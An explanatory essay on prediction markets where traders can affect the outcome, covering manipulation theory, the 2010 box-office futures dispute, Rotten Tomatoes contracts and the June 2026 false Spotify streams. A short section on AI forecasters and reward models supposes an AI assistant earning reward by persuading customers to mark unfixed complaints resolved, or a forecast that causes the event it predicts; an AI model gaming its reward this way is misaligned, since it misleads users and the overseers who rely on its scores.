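# Prediction markets whose traders can move the result, and what they show about training AI on outcomes it can affect

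## How a prediction contract settles, and how a trader can change the result

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events, such as an election or a month's snowfall. The typical contract, called an event contract, pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Brokers and party politicians bet openly on elections around Wall Street between 1880 and 1944, and the University of Iowa has run a small academic exchange since 1988, but the boom is recent. Exchanges supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, listed about five new event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020 and about 1,600 in 2025, according to the CFTC's request for comment, *Prediction Markets* (2026). Monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two best-known venues, rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24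 billion in April 2026, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026).

People read the price of an event contract as a probability. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow trades at 40 cents. A trader who puts the chance of rain at 55 percent expects to gain an average of 15 cents by buying it. Someone who puts the chance at 30 percent expects to gain by selling. Purchases push the price up and sales push it down until the money on the two sides balances. The resulting price is roughly the average of the traders' estimates, weighted by how much each trader will stake.

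A contract's price is a decent but inexact estimate of the event's probability. On Manifold, a large platform that runs mostly on play money, contracts priced near 40 percent have paid out about 40 percent of the time. Prices in the old New York betting markets were less well calibrated. Rhode and Strumpf (2006) found in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* that candidates priced above 70 cents were virtually certain to win.

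### From event to payment

A prediction contract pays out based on a report of what happened. The report comes from a resolution source, which can be a publication, sensor, price feed or official body. The exchange then applies the contract's written rules to the report and pays the winners, a step called settlement or resolution.

*The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, by the law firm Dechert, gives the example of a contract that splits a dollar between buyer and seller instead of paying it all to one of them. The buyer's share is the fraction of days in January 2026 with at least an inch of snow in New York City, and the seller receives the rest. The split therefore depends on someone's measurement of the snowfall. In the example, a participant buys at 10 cents and 7 of the 31 days have enough snow, so the buyer collects about 23 cents and the seller about 77.

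A contract can also pay on a different event from the one traders have in mind. Iowa's main contract on the 2000 presidential election paid on the popular vote. When the television networks declared that George W. Bush had won the Electoral College, the price of the Bush contract rose to nearly a dollar. But Al Gore won the popular vote, so the Bush contract paid nothing.

### Four kinds of interference

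Price manipulation is trading to move a contract's market price without changing the event or its record. On 15 October 2004, the contract on Bush's re-election fell from 54 points to 10 within three minutes on TradeSports, an exchange in Dublin. TradeSports confirmed that one investor's large trades had caused the fall. Commentators suspected the investor of trying to make Bush look weak, but nobody established the motive.

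In outcome manipulation, a trader changes the event that a contract is about. For example, an engineer might bet that her team will miss a deadline and then work slowly. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) had this kind of case in mind in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, which presents what they believed was the first formal model of the problem. Firms such as Google and Hewlett-Packard were running internal markets at the time.

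Source tampering changes the record of an event but not the event itself. For example, a seller of the snow contract could sweep the measuring board before the observer arrives. The contract would then pay as if less snow had fallen in New York.

Trading on inside knowledge does not in itself change the result. A congressional aide who has seen the private vote count, for example, could buy the contract on the bill and wait. According to Dechert, a February 2026 advisory from CFTC enforcement staff lists the misuse of confidential information separately from fraud and manipulation. The advisory came after an exchange closed two cases of alleged trading on non-public information, according to Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm. But a trader can have both inside knowledge and influence over the result, like the congressional staffer in Chakraborty and Das's *On Manipulation in Prediction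 Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014), who knows more than the public about a coming vote and can also influence it. Such traders often know more because of their influence, so a market that excluded everyone who could influence the event would lose some of its best-informed traders.

US law relies on the assumption that traders cannot change the result. One of its definitions covers events "beyond the control of the parties to the relevant contract", and exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* reports that in March 2026 CFTC staff applied the second requirement to contracts that settle on the action of one person or a small group, such as a referee. The final rule that the commission approved on 4 December 2026, reported in Newsroom America's *CFTC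 Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026), concerns a separate power to ban contracts on activities such as war, terrorism or gaming as contrary to the public interest.

### When a push pays

Take a trader who holds *n* contracts, each paying $1 if the event happens. The chance of that is *p*. By spending *C* the trader can raise it to *q*. The holding was worth *np* on average and is now worth *nq*, so the push pays if

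*n*(*q* − *p*) > *C*.

What the trader originally paid for the contracts does not enter, because that money has gone either way. It does enter for someone who plans the whole scheme in advance. If the contracts cost *a* each on average, the scheme pays if

*n*(*q* − *a*) > *C*.

*C* should include everything the push costs, among it the expected penalty if someone notices.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a town's appeal for a new library roof reaches its target by Friday. The appeal has a 40 percent chance of succeeding, and a $600 donation would raise that to 90 percent. The donation adds 50 cents to the expected payout of each contract, so a trader who holds 1,200 contracts would break even on average by donating. A trader with 1,000 contracts would lose $100 on average, and one with 2,000 would gain $400.

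In a thin market, however, where there is so little trading that a modest order moves the price, the trader can't get 2,000 contracts at 40 cents. Many small markets sell through an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by formula. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes a common version. The program holds *Y* "yes" contracts and *N* "no" contracts and prices "yes" at *N*/(*N* + *Y*). Each sale must leave the product of the two reserves unchanged, so the price of "yes" rises as the program's supply of "yes" contracts falls. A buyer who pays *x* dollars receives *x* + *Y* − *NY*/(*N* + *x*) contracts.

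Suppose the program holds 1,200 "yes" and 800 "no" contracts, which gives "yes" a price of 40 cents. Buying 2,000 "yes" contracts then costs about $1,265, an average of 63 cents each, and raises the price to about 82 cents. After the donation, the contracts are worth $1,800 on average. That leaves a gain of $535, which doesn't cover the $600 donation. Even the best order size leaves only about $572. If the reserves were ten times as large, the same 2,000 contracts would cost about $849, and the trader would make roughly $350 after paying for the donation. On exchanges that match buyers with sellers directly, the trader is limited by how many contracts are offered at low prices.

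Low volume does little to protect an event that costs almost nothing to change. If the push costs $20 instead of $600, even the thin market is deep enough to make it profitable. A large purchase also usually raises *a* above *p*, so some pushes make sense for a person who already holds the contracts but not for one who would have to buy them first. This means a bettor who bought with no plan to interfere can still have a reason to do so on the last afternoon.

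Traders on the other side may be able to push as well. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model each trader *i* chooses an effort *m*ᵢ, positive or negative, at a cost that climbs ever more steeply. If π is the probability that a trader assigns to the event,

log(π/(1 − π)) = prior log-odds + evidence + the sum of all the *m*ᵢ.

Each trader tries to bring about the outcome they bet on. Opposing efforts partly cancel, which wastes the effort that cancels, but they seldom cancel completely. A small effort *m* shifts a probability π by about π(1 − π)*m*, which is largest when π is one-half, so the trader whose belief is nearer to one-half gets more movement from the same effort and tries harder. With two equally risk-averse traders, the net effect is to make the event more likely when the price is below 50 cents and less likely when it is above. The model assumes that traders are too small to affect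 the market price, which Ottaviani and Sørensen call "perhaps unrealistic". They left it to others to measure how much manipulation occurs.

### What experiments on price manipulation found

For years the research on manipulation was reassuring. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who wants the price to be near some target that the other traders don't know. If those traders are right about the target on average, they can allow for the manipulator's influence, and the average target has no effect on prices. The remaining effect is unpredictable buying and selling, and anyone with real information can gain more by trading against it. This gives more people a reason to become informed, which can make the price *more* accurate. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators* describes manipulators more plainly as, in essence,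 "noise traders", whose trades have no correlation with information about the asset's value.

Field evidence showed the same pattern. The TradeSports price recovered within an hour of the 2004 raid. The raid may still have been worth the money as publicity, since it cost about $20,000 and drew wide press coverage, while a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* cost $200,000. Rhode and Strumpf found 46 charges of manipulation, sham bets or bluffing in the old New York newspapers, and the price movements around the alleged manipulations mostly faded within days. One of the two also ran an experiment on Iowa's 2000 election markets, making eleven planned trades whose direction depended on a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2 percent of all trading in those markets. Prices jumped, but half of the effect disappeared within two hours and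 all of it within twelve.

Eleven trades on one election are limited evidence. Rasooly and Rozzi tested the claim on 817 Manifold markets, which they randomly assigned to three groups. They bought "yes" in one group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought "no" in another until it fell by 5, and left the third alone. Their purchases created a 10-point gap between the "yes" and "no" groups, which shrank to about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

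Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that these nudges lasted, while the Iowa ones vanished, because traders who treat the price as evidence revise their beliefs towards the manipulated price and then have less reason to correct it. Their results loosely fit this explanation. Prices recovered by 47 percent in a week where the forecasting site Metaculus carried the same question, giving traders another forecast to consult, against 23 percent elsewhere, though the difference is only weakly significant. Markets with more traders also recovered faster. A presidential election is about the hardest case for a manipulator because polls and news steadily give traders other evidence.

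The Manifold markets were small, with an average of 27 traders at the time of the bet, and the experimenters excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units of the site's currency, about $2, to move. Users could turn their winnings into charitable donations but not into cash. In a follow-up on 110 markets with a currency redeemable for dollars, at an average of $15.72 per trade, the gap also shrank substantially over six days but never closed. So the effects of small nudges in small markets can persist for weeks. Neither experiment tested a large push in a market worth millions.

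Thin trading therefore makes the price easier to move but limits what a trader can earn by changing the event.

### Why those findings do not cover a changed outcome

In all of this work, the people trying to move the price cannot affect the event. The experimenters could not make a candidate win, and the manipulator in Hanson and Oprea's model cares about the price but cannot change what the contract pays. Other traders can therefore profit by correcting the price. If someone pushes the library contract from 40 cents to 60 and the true chance is still 40 percent, a better-informed trader sells at 60 and expects to gain 20 cents a contract.

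If the same buyer also makes the $600 donation, the true chance is 90 percent, and the trader who sold at 60 cents expects to lose 30 cents. The buyer's order is no longer noise, because it carries accurate information about an event the buyer is about to bring about. Anyone who suspects the plan does better by buying too than by selling to the buyer. Dai and colleagues make a related point about contracts on asset prices, where the older reassurance fails because holders can trade the asset itself at the moment of settlement.

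Accuracy also stops being a useful test when traders can change the result. Chakraborty and Das model two people, Alice and Bob, who may trade in turn and then each cast a vote that helps to decide the payout. If Bob is likely to trade and Alice expects his private evidence to favour "yes", she moves the price to a level fixed in advance, which is 75 cents under one common pricing formula. Bob's best response is to raise the price to $1 and vote "yes" with her, and they share the profit. The final price matches the outcome exactly, so a researcher who scored this market on its forecasts would give it full marks, even though Bob ignored his own evidence and voted to match Alice's trade.

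### AI forecasters and reward models

An AI forecaster is an AI system, usually a large language model, that answers questions about the future with probabilities. Developers can train one on real outcomes. Once the outcome is known, a formula called a scoring rule scores the forecast against it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is the system's equivalent of a trader's payout. Suppose the system forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The forecast scores well, and training reinforces it whether the system detected a weak bank or helped cause a sound one to fail. This can happen without the system wanting or planning anything. The system's incentive resembles the trader's, but only experiments on AI systems can establish whether their behaviour follows it.

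Developers train a reward model to score another AI system's outputs, then use the scores to train that system. Many reward models learn from people's judgements of which of two answers is better; others learn from what happened afterwards. For example, a customer-service assistant's reward model might predict whether the customer will mark a complaint as resolved. The reward model resembles a trader because its training rewards correct predictions of a result, but it is the assistant whose replies help to determine that result. The assistant can get a high score by fixing the fault, which changes the event, or by persuading the customer to press "resolved" while the fault remains, which would be source tampering in a prediction market.

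## Film contracts: box-office receipts and review scores

In the spring of 2010, two new exchanges, Cantor Futures Exchange and Media Derivatives, asked the CFTC for permission to list contracts on the ticket sales of individual films. Cantor Fitzgerald, the investment firm behind Cantor Futures Exchange, already ran the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money game in which people bet on how well films would do. Film companies objected that a film's distributor, which markets it and places it in cinemas, can greatly influence its ticket sales. Congress banned the contracts that July, before anyone had traded one.

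### What the contracts paid on

Shilts (2010) described the proposals to the CFTC's commissioners in *Statement of Richard Shilts, Director, Division of Market Oversight*. Cantor chose the action film *The Expendables* for its contract, which paid $1 for every $1 million the film took at the domestic box office in its first four weeks. If the film took $100 million, the contract would pay $100, so someone who had bought at $90 would gain $10 and the seller would lose $10.

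Media Derivatives based two contracts on the opening-weekend receipts of the crime film *Takers*. One paid $50 for every $1 million of receipts within a fixed range, which capped what either side could lose. The other, an event contract, paid $5,000 if receipts reached a stated figure and nothing otherwise.

The contracts settled on a box-office total calculated by the film's distributor, so the source was less independent than it looked. Rentrak, a measurement company with no stake in any film, collected ticket sales electronically from most cinemas. The remaining cinemas reported to the distributor, which added their figures to Rentrak's and sent the total back for Rentrak to pass on to the press. Rentrak's own data usually made up about 98 percent of the total.

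At a CFTC hearing on 19 May 2010, Cantor's president, Richard Jaycobs, gave the example of *Iron Man 2*. The electronic count from 4,204 cinemas was $156.7 million, while the studio's figure, which included 176 more cinemas, was $159.2 million. Jaycobs said that Cantor could have settled on the electronic count alone but had feared that a lower number would anger the studios: "We wanted to make friends with the MPAA" (transcript, *Public Meeting to Consider the Trading of Contracts Based on Motion Picture*, 2010). The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), which represented the six major studios, still opposed the contracts.

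### From approval to ban

The CFTC approved Media Derivatives as an exchange on 16 April and Cantor on 20 April, but it required both to seek separate approval for their film contracts. Also on 16 April, Senator Blanche Lincoln, who chaired the committee that oversees the CFTC, added a ban on film futures to a derivatives bill, according to a Bloomberg story quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Will the Cftc Allow the Newly Approved Box Office Futures Exchange*.

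The law at the time required the CFTC to approve a contract unless it found a violation. On 14 June it approved the *Takers* contracts, though two of the five commissioners dissented. The majority compared film revenue to a company's earnings per share, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal regulators approve investment vehicle to allow box-office futures trading*. The dissenters argued mainly that opening-weekend sales were not a "commodity". The majority also found that the contracts were not readily susceptible to manipulation, as FOW's *Movie futures decision splits the CFTC* reported.

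Chilton (2010), one of the dissenters, argued instead in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton on MDEX Application* that studios would have "a heavy hand in controlling the box office returns". Chilton added that a rule keeping them out would leave the market with few people who had film risks to insure against.

The CFTC approved the *Expendables* contract on 28 June, with changes meant to stop insiders at the studio or distributor from abusing the market, according to Hedgeweek's *cftc approves cantors futures contract expendables*. Three weeks later the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that followed the 2008 crisis, removed box-office receipts from the legal definition of a commodity. Gogel (2011) pointed out in *The Case for Domestic Box Office Receipt Derivatives* that this left onions and box-office receipts as the only two commodities on which Americans could not trade derivatives.

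### Who could move the receipts

Nobody at the hearing denied that distributors influence ticket sales. Jaycobs agreed that they decide advertising budgets, release dates and the number of screens. Participants disagreed about whether anyone would use those powers to profit from a contract.

A week later the Independent Film & Television Alliance (2010) joined the studios, the cinema owners and two labour organisations in a letter that listed ways to change a film's receipts. A distributor acting alone could change the advertising, the number of cinemas, or the release date so that the film faced different competitors. A large cinema chain could drop the film or move it to a smaller auditorium. Chilton added smaller influences at the hearing, such as whether a star appears on a talk show just before the opening.

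An article attached to the letter described how a studio might profit from a flop. In its example, a studio realises during filming that its movie will flop like *Gigli*, a notorious failure that cost $54 million to make. The studio bets on low receipts, then cuts the marketing budget or adds 30 bad minutes to the film.

Scott Harbinson, who represented film crews and directors, described a cheaper method, in which a dishonest union official could bet against a low-budget film and then call a strike. The exchanges' plans left little opportunity for this. They intended to start with wide releases, about 150 films a year, and Cantor would list a film only about six months before it opened, when most of the shooting is usually over.

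The exchanges and their supporters replied that no studio would sabotage its own film. Schuyler Moore, a film-finance lawyer, said a studio would lose money, stock value and goodwill, so this was "never going to happen in our lifetime". Alice Neuhauser, who had managed financing for films including *Terminator 2*, said anyone inside a studio who tried it would lose their job. Jaycobs argued that a film with $50 million in sales depends on 5 to 10 million separate decisions to buy a ticket. Marketing can influence those decisions, but Jaycobs thought an attempt to control them would be easy to detect, because a distributor would be acting against its own film.

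These replies deal with attempts to lower receipts. Moore thought attempts to raise them were harmless, since studios always try to sell as many tickets as they can. But anyone who has sold the contract loses money when receipts rise, whatever the studio's motive. A studio that bought contracts and then doubled its advertising would be making the sellers pay for part of the campaign. This would also be much harder to detect than sabotage, because it looks like ordinary marketing. Shilts asked at the hearing whether a change in a studio's budget would be manipulation or just "part of their normal business operations", and nobody resolved the question.

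Robert Pisano, who headed the MPAA, had a different worry. He said that if the press reported heavy betting against a film, the bets would become a self-fulfilling prophecy, even if nobody changed the film itself. Moore explained that the industry feared cinemas would not book a film whose contract price was falling, and that the public would stay away. If so, a trader could lower a film's receipts just by pushing down the price.

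Moore called the fear paranoia and said the Hollywood Stock Exchange had published prices since 1995 without affecting attendance at a single film. That is some evidence against the fear, but Moore gave no data, and a real-money price might attract more attention than a price in a game. Michael Burns of Lionsgate, which was about to release *The Expendables*, expected studios to respond to a low price by changing their commercials, which would tend to make the price wrong. Pisano conceded that a studio might also advertise a high price.

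### What a push would have earned

Both exchanges proposed position limits, which cap the number of contracts one trader may hold (*n* in the profit condition). With fewer contracts, a push must cost less to be profitable. The two exchanges' limits gave very different results.

Cantor proposed a limit of 10,000 contracts. At $1 per $1 million of receipts, a trader with the maximum bet against a film would gain $10,000 if the film took $1 million less. Jaycobs said that cinemas keep roughly half of the ticket money, so a distributor that drove away $1 million of sales would immediately lose about $500,000, or 50 times what the bet paid. A studio would also be unlikely to spend more on advertising just to earn an extra cent on each dollar of tickets. The limit also made the contract less useful for insurance. Burns wanted to sell 10 percent of a film's receipts in advance, but 10,000 contracts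 covered only 1 percent. A larger sale would have needed an exemption, and exemptions would go to the people with the closest ties to the film.

Media Derivatives proposed a limit of 25,000 contracts, each worth $50 per $1 million of box-office receipts. A trader with the maximum bet against *Takers* would gain $1.25 million for each $1 million of lost ticket sales, as long as receipts stayed within the contract's range. The distributor's immediate loss would be smaller, at $500,000 for each $1 million.

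A studio that owned the whole film would have more to lose than that. Burns estimated that a film with $100 million in ticket sales earns about $200 million in total in North America. If television and home-video income fell in proportion, each $1 million of lost ticket sales would cost the studio another $1 million or so, for a total of about $1.5 million. The loss would be larger if a weak opening damaged the following weeks, and smaller if the audience came a week late. On these rough figures, sabotage wouldn't be profitable for a full owner, and Moore and Neuhauser were probably right about such studios.

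But distributors often own only part of a film, or none of it, which weakens the argument that nobody would sabotage their own film. Clark Hallren, a former film banker, told the CFTC that outside producers supplied perhaps 30 to 40 percent of a typical studio's releases. In some deals the studio put up no money and earned only a distribution fee. If that fee were 10 percent of the film's income, the studio would lose about $150,000 for each $1 million of missing ticket sales, while the maximum bet on the Media Derivatives contract would gain $1.25 million.

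The $5,000 event contract offered even more, since one trader could hold contracts with a total payout of $125 million at the proposed limit of 25,000. Suppose *Takers* is heading for an opening just under $20 million, the contract pays if it reaches $20 million, and the chance of that is 40 percent. If a trader raises the chance to 60 percent by buying $1 million worth of tickets, each contract becomes worth $1,000 more on average. The trader then breaks even with 1,000 contracts, or 4 percent of the limit. A distributor would need only about 500, because it would get half of the ticket money back.

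A trader might not have been able to buy 1,000 contracts at a good price. At $2,000 each they would cost $2 million, and sellers would have to put up another $3 million. Robert Swagger, who ran Media Derivatives, told the hearing that the positions needed to sink a competitor's film made no economic sense. When asked, he confirmed that this assumed a widely traded contract. But a large position would have been cheaper to build in a busy market, so the best protection against manipulation might have been low demand for the contract.

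Tampering with the record would have been harder. A distributor could have inflated the part of the total that it collected itself, which for *Iron Man 2* was about $2.4 million. But Cantor had spent a year comparing the studios' totals with its own estimates, and the average difference was about 0.13 percent. Adding a false $1 million to the total for *Iron Man 2* would have created a difference of more than 0.6 percent, which ought to have prompted questions. In their letter, the film companies objected that Rentrak's coverage varied from film to film and that the public could not know the coverage in advance. If so, the same difference would be harder to interpret for some films than for others.

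The exchanges also restricted who could trade. Media Derivatives barred the studio employees who compiled the receipts, and required a firewall between them and whoever decided on a studio's trades. Cantor's broader rule barred anyone with important unpublished information, including changes to the release date, the number of cinemas or the advertising budget. According to the letter, nearly everyone with money in a film would have such information, so the rule would exclude the very people the contracts were supposed to help. Moore disliked such restrictions because they keep information out of the market. A farmer who knows that locusts have arrived may trade grain futures, Moore said, and the price then reflects that knowledge. The comparison fits traders who have private information but not those who can affect the result, because the farmer didn't cause the locusts to arrive.

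Chilton mentioned a contract on a basket of films from several studios, such as a whole summer's releases. This would have avoided much of the problem, because a single distributor would have had far less influence over the total. Neither exchange had proposed such a contract.

According to Gogel, no US exchange had ever traded a box-office derivative before the ban, so neither the studios nor the exchanges could cite past trading as evidence about manipulation. The arithmetic suggests that Cantor's contract was too small to be worth manipulating at its proposed limit, and that the studios had more reason to worry about the contracts on *Takers*.

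### Box-office contracts since the ban

The exclusion remains in the Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on futures. It covers box-office receipts and "any index, measure, value, or data" related to them, so an exchange cannot avoid it by listing contracts on, say, a ranking of the weekend's top films by sales. Polymarket's international exchange, which operates outside CFTC supervision, has listed contracts on opening weekends.

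Kalshi, a US exchange, lists contracts on whether a film's score on Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects reviews, will be above a stated number. The score is the percentage of approved critics' reviews that are positive. Each review counts as either positive or negative, so a lukewarm recommendation raises the score as much as a rave.

If *F* of a film's *N* reviews are positive, *k* more positive reviews change the score to (*F* + *k*)/(*N* + *k*), and *k* more negative ones change it to *F*/(*N* + *k*). A film with 40 reviews and a score of 75 percent has 30 positive reviews. One more negative review lowers the score to 73 percent, so a single late critic could decide a contract that pays at 75 or above. Four negative reviews in a row would lower it to 68 percent. Raising the score takes more reviews because most are already positive, and reaching 80 percent would take ten positive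 reviews in a row. If the film had 300 reviews, one negative review would lower the score by only a quarter of a point, and reaching 80 percent would take 75 positive ones.

A critic can therefore move the score most easily for small films, and for any film in the first days after critics begin to publish. Changing a verdict from mildly positive to mildly negative, or publishing on Friday instead of Monday, takes almost no effort. The main deterrent is the risk of being caught and losing approved status. Small films are also likely to have thin markets, which limit the profit from moving a score, but this offers little protection when so little effort is needed.

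There is good evidence that people have tried to influence review scores for commercial reasons. Lane Brown reported in *New York* magazine in 2023 that a publicity company, Bunker 15, had paid some little-known critics $50 or more for a review. One of its films, *Ophelia*, had a score of 46 percent after 13 reviews. Eight more reviews appeared, seven of them positive, and the score rose to 62 percent, just above the 60 percent at which Rotten Tomatoes labels a film "fresh". Rotten Tomatoes removed several of the company's films after the magazine's inquiries. No prediction contract was involved, since the *Ophelia* reviews appeared before Kalshi opened, but at $50 each, eight reviews would cost only $400.

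Kalshi's rulebook bars insiders from trading if they have important non-public information about a contract's subject or can influence it. On a plain reading, this excludes a critic with an unpublished review, the film's publicists and the staff of Rotten Tomatoes. The exchange can compare its customers' names with the list of critics, but a friend who bets for a critic would be much harder to find.

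## The Spotify chart contract and the false streams of June 2026

Anyone with a Spotify account can add to a song's play count, whereas a film's Rotten Tomatoes score depends on a limited list of approved critics. Kalshi lists contracts on Spotify's charts, and trading in its music contracts had passed $400 million for the year by late April 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity* (2026).

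At the end of June, about half a million false streams pushed "Earrings", a song by Malcolm Todd, to first place on Spotify's daily US chart. Kalshi paid the people who had bet on Todd, and Spotify removed the streams the next day. Nobody has established who was behind them, and there is no suggestion that Todd or his team was involved.

### What the contract asked

An artist's contract paid $1 if the artist had "a #1 song on any Spotify Daily Top Songs USA chart in June". This condition is given in *Who will have a #1 song on Spotify USA in June*, from the broker Robinhood, which offered the same contract to its customers. The prices fit this condition, since the five leading artists' contracts at one point cost $2.55 in total, which makes sense only if several artists could win. Several outlets, including Music Business Worldwide, wrongly described the contract as a bet on the most-streamed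 song in the US in June.

This made the contract much easier to manipulate, because "Earrings" needed only one day in first place rather than a whole month above its rivals.

Reports also differ on what a winning bet paid. PYMNTS's *Kalshi Probes Trading Spike After Spotify Detects Song Chart Manipulation*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Kalshi's traders put Todd's chance at about 2.5 percent in the week before the jump, and that people who bet on him that week made about 20 times their outlay. Benzinga's *Spotify Deleted 500,000 Fake Malcolm Todd Streams* puts the figure at roughly 30 times. A contract bought at 2.5 cents would have returned 40 times its cost, before fees. A return of 20 times implies an average price of 5 cents, and 30 times implies a little over 3 cents. Buyers probably paid different prices, since heavy buying would have pushed the price up.

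### From the first warning to the payout

Caleb Davies, a trader who lost $4,500 betting against Todd, gives the most detailed account. In *‘The Whistleblower’ Explains*, Davies (2026) describes his routine for the end of each month. New music usually comes out on Fridays, so after the last Friday the top of the chart seldom changes. Davies would then bet a couple of hundred thousand dollars against artists with no realistic chance, hoping to earn a couple of thousand.

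On Saturday 27 June, two other songs, Olivia Dean's "Man I Need" and Drake's "Janice STFU", had a sharp rise in listeners on a day when their streams normally fall. All of the increase came from the US. Spotify publishes each daily chart the following day, and Davies noticed the pattern on Sunday night.

Monday's update, which covered Sunday's listening, looked stranger still. Of the roughly 200 songs on both days' charts, 195 had lost streams, one was flat, and only four had gained. Two of those four were new, smaller songs. The other two were "Man I Need" and "Janice STFU", neither of which had reached first place.

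Davies then looked for someone with a reason to inflate the streams. Polymarket had a similar contract, and its trades are public. One account there held more than 100,000 contracts on Dean and more than 20,000 on Drake. Someone with the same username had advertised a stream-boosting service on Reddit four years earlier. Davies accepted that this did not prove who was behind the streams.

Davies sent the evidence to Spotify and Kalshi and asked Kalshi to delay payment until it had investigated. Robert DeNault, Kalshi's head of enforcement, promised to look into it but said "the main point of contention is with Polymarket, not Kalshi". But both exchanges settled bets using Spotify's figures, so false streams bought to win a bet on one could also decide bets on the other.

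On Tuesday 30 June, Spotify published the chart for Monday. "Earrings" had risen from fourth place to first, with nearly 70 percent more streams than on Sunday. Polymarket had no contract on Todd, so nobody could have made money there from the result. Davies pointed this out to DeNault, who replied about six hours later that only Spotify could say whether the numbers were genuine. DeNault added that others had suggested "some plausible reasons" why they might be. Kalshi paid out minutes after that reply.

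On Wednesday 1 July, Spotify removed 523,000 streams from the total for "Earrings". Many outlets reported that the song then fell to fourth, and Gil (2026), in *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets*, says that updated charts showed it in fourth place on Wednesday. But Davies says that the song would have been fourth on Monday 29 June without the false streams, and that Spotify never revises a daily chart after publishing it. If so, "Earrings" is still officially the top song for that Monday.

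### What "11.24 sigma" means

Davies also posted that the jump was an "11.24 sigma event", with odds of about 1 in 77 octillion (77 followed by 27 zeros). Sigma, or σ, is the standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity usually varies. Davies had collected the song's change in streams from each Sunday to the next Monday. If *x* is the change on 29 June and μ is the average change, the claim is that

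(*x* − μ)/σ = 11.24.

The figure of 1 in 77 octillion assumes that the changes follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, in which very large deviations almost never happen. The year had contained only about 25 earlier Mondays, far too few to show that the changes follow this pattern. Songs also jump for ordinary reasons, and "Earrings", first released in 2024, owed its revival to TikTok. Without assuming a particular distribution, we can conclude only that a deviation this large happens at most once in 126 times (1 in 11.24²).

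Even with the right distribution, the figure would be the chance of such a jump in an ordinary week, not the chance that these streams were real.

The details of the jump are better evidence. Garbage Day's *Spotify And Kalshi Are Fighting Over Whether Malcolm Todd Has Fans* used data from Kworb, which tracks Spotify's numbers and does not adjust them afterwards. On 29 June the song beat its previous best day by more than half a million streams, almost all from the US, and Garbage Day found nothing in Todd's promotion or online following to explain the increase. The strongest evidence is Spotify's conclusion that bots produced many of the streams, because Spotify can examine the accounts behind them.

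### What the scheme could have earned

The price of these streams is unknown, but royalty fraud, in which people use bots to play their own songs and collect the royalties, gives a rough figure. Garbage Day mentions a man convicted in March 2026 who had done this billions of times with AI-generated songs. The fraud makes money only if a false stream costs less than the royalty it earns, which is typically half a cent or less. At half a cent each, 523,000 streams would cost about $2,600. The real cost may have been higher, because these streams had to come from US accounts and arrive within a day.

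Davies says that open interest in the Todd contract, the total amount outstanding, rose from $2,000 to more than $70,000 in the days before the false streams. Open interest did not rise like this for other artists with no realistic chance. If the figure counts $1 for each contract, the new buyers acquired about 68,000 contracts. At an average of 5 cents, they would have paid $3,400 and collected $68,000. Their profit of $64,600 would have been about 25 times the estimated cost of the streams, so the scheme would have been profitable even if the streams had cost ten times as much.

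More than one person may have held those contracts. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification Regarding the Initial Listing* (2024), which sets out the terms of a closely related Spotify contract, limits each member to $25,000 on any one song or artist. Suppose a trader bought 25,000 contracts at 5 cents and spent $2,600 on streams. By the profit condition *n*(*q* − *a*) > *C*, the plan makes money on average if its chance of success, *q*, is above roughly 15 percent. The trader could therefore expect to profit even if Spotify caught most such attempts in time. The $2,600 is also far less than the $1 million worth of tickets it took to raise the receipts of *Takers* in the earlier example.

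A thin market usually limits the profit from such schemes, but Davies's month-end routine shows why it gave little protection here. Anyone betting against an artist with almost no chance of winning is in effect selling "yes" contracts on that artist at a low price. With "yes" at 2.5 cents, Davies's $4,500 would have bought about 4,600 "no" contracts and earned about $115 if Todd had lost. Traders who accept those terms are relying on the result being nearly certain, and they are making a very bad bet if somebody can change it for a few thousand dollars.

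None of this proves that bettors bought the streams. Traders bought the contracts before the jump, which suggests that someone expected it, but DeNault told Davies that Kalshi had seen no evidence of traders "suspiciously benefiting". Complete Music Update's *Spotify zaps half a million streams* notes that Spotify confirmed the streams were artificial but did not say who was responsible. Kalshi knows who bought the contracts and Spotify knows which accounts played the song, so together they are best placed to find out.

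### Why the correction came too late

Spotify says it pays no royalties on manipulated streams. It can keep that promise if it finds them before the royalties go out, even if the chart has already been published. But a contract that settles within hours relies on the first published figure, so a later correction does not change the payout.

Under Kalshi's 2024 terms, the contract expires at the first 10 a.m. New York time after Spotify releases the chart, and Kalshi ignores any later revision. Kalshi's *STREAMRANK*, a more general set of terms for streaming charts, has the same rule on revisions. The June contract may have had different terms, but Kalshi's behaviour was consistent with both documents.

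Such a rule makes sense because traders need to know when a bet is over. People who have lost money have a strong incentive to dispute the result, and an exchange that stopped payment whenever one of them complained would seldom pay on time. Davies himself had money at stake when he asked for a delay.

But Kalshi could have waited. Under both sets of terms, it may review the outcome before settlement, and even without a review it has until the day after expiry to pay. For a contract that expired on Tuesday, the deadline would have been Wednesday, the day Spotify removed the streams. Davies says that Kalshi had taken three days to pay on one artist earlier in June and more than a week on another. A short delay also costs winners little, about 2 cents on every $100 for two days at 4 percent annual interest.

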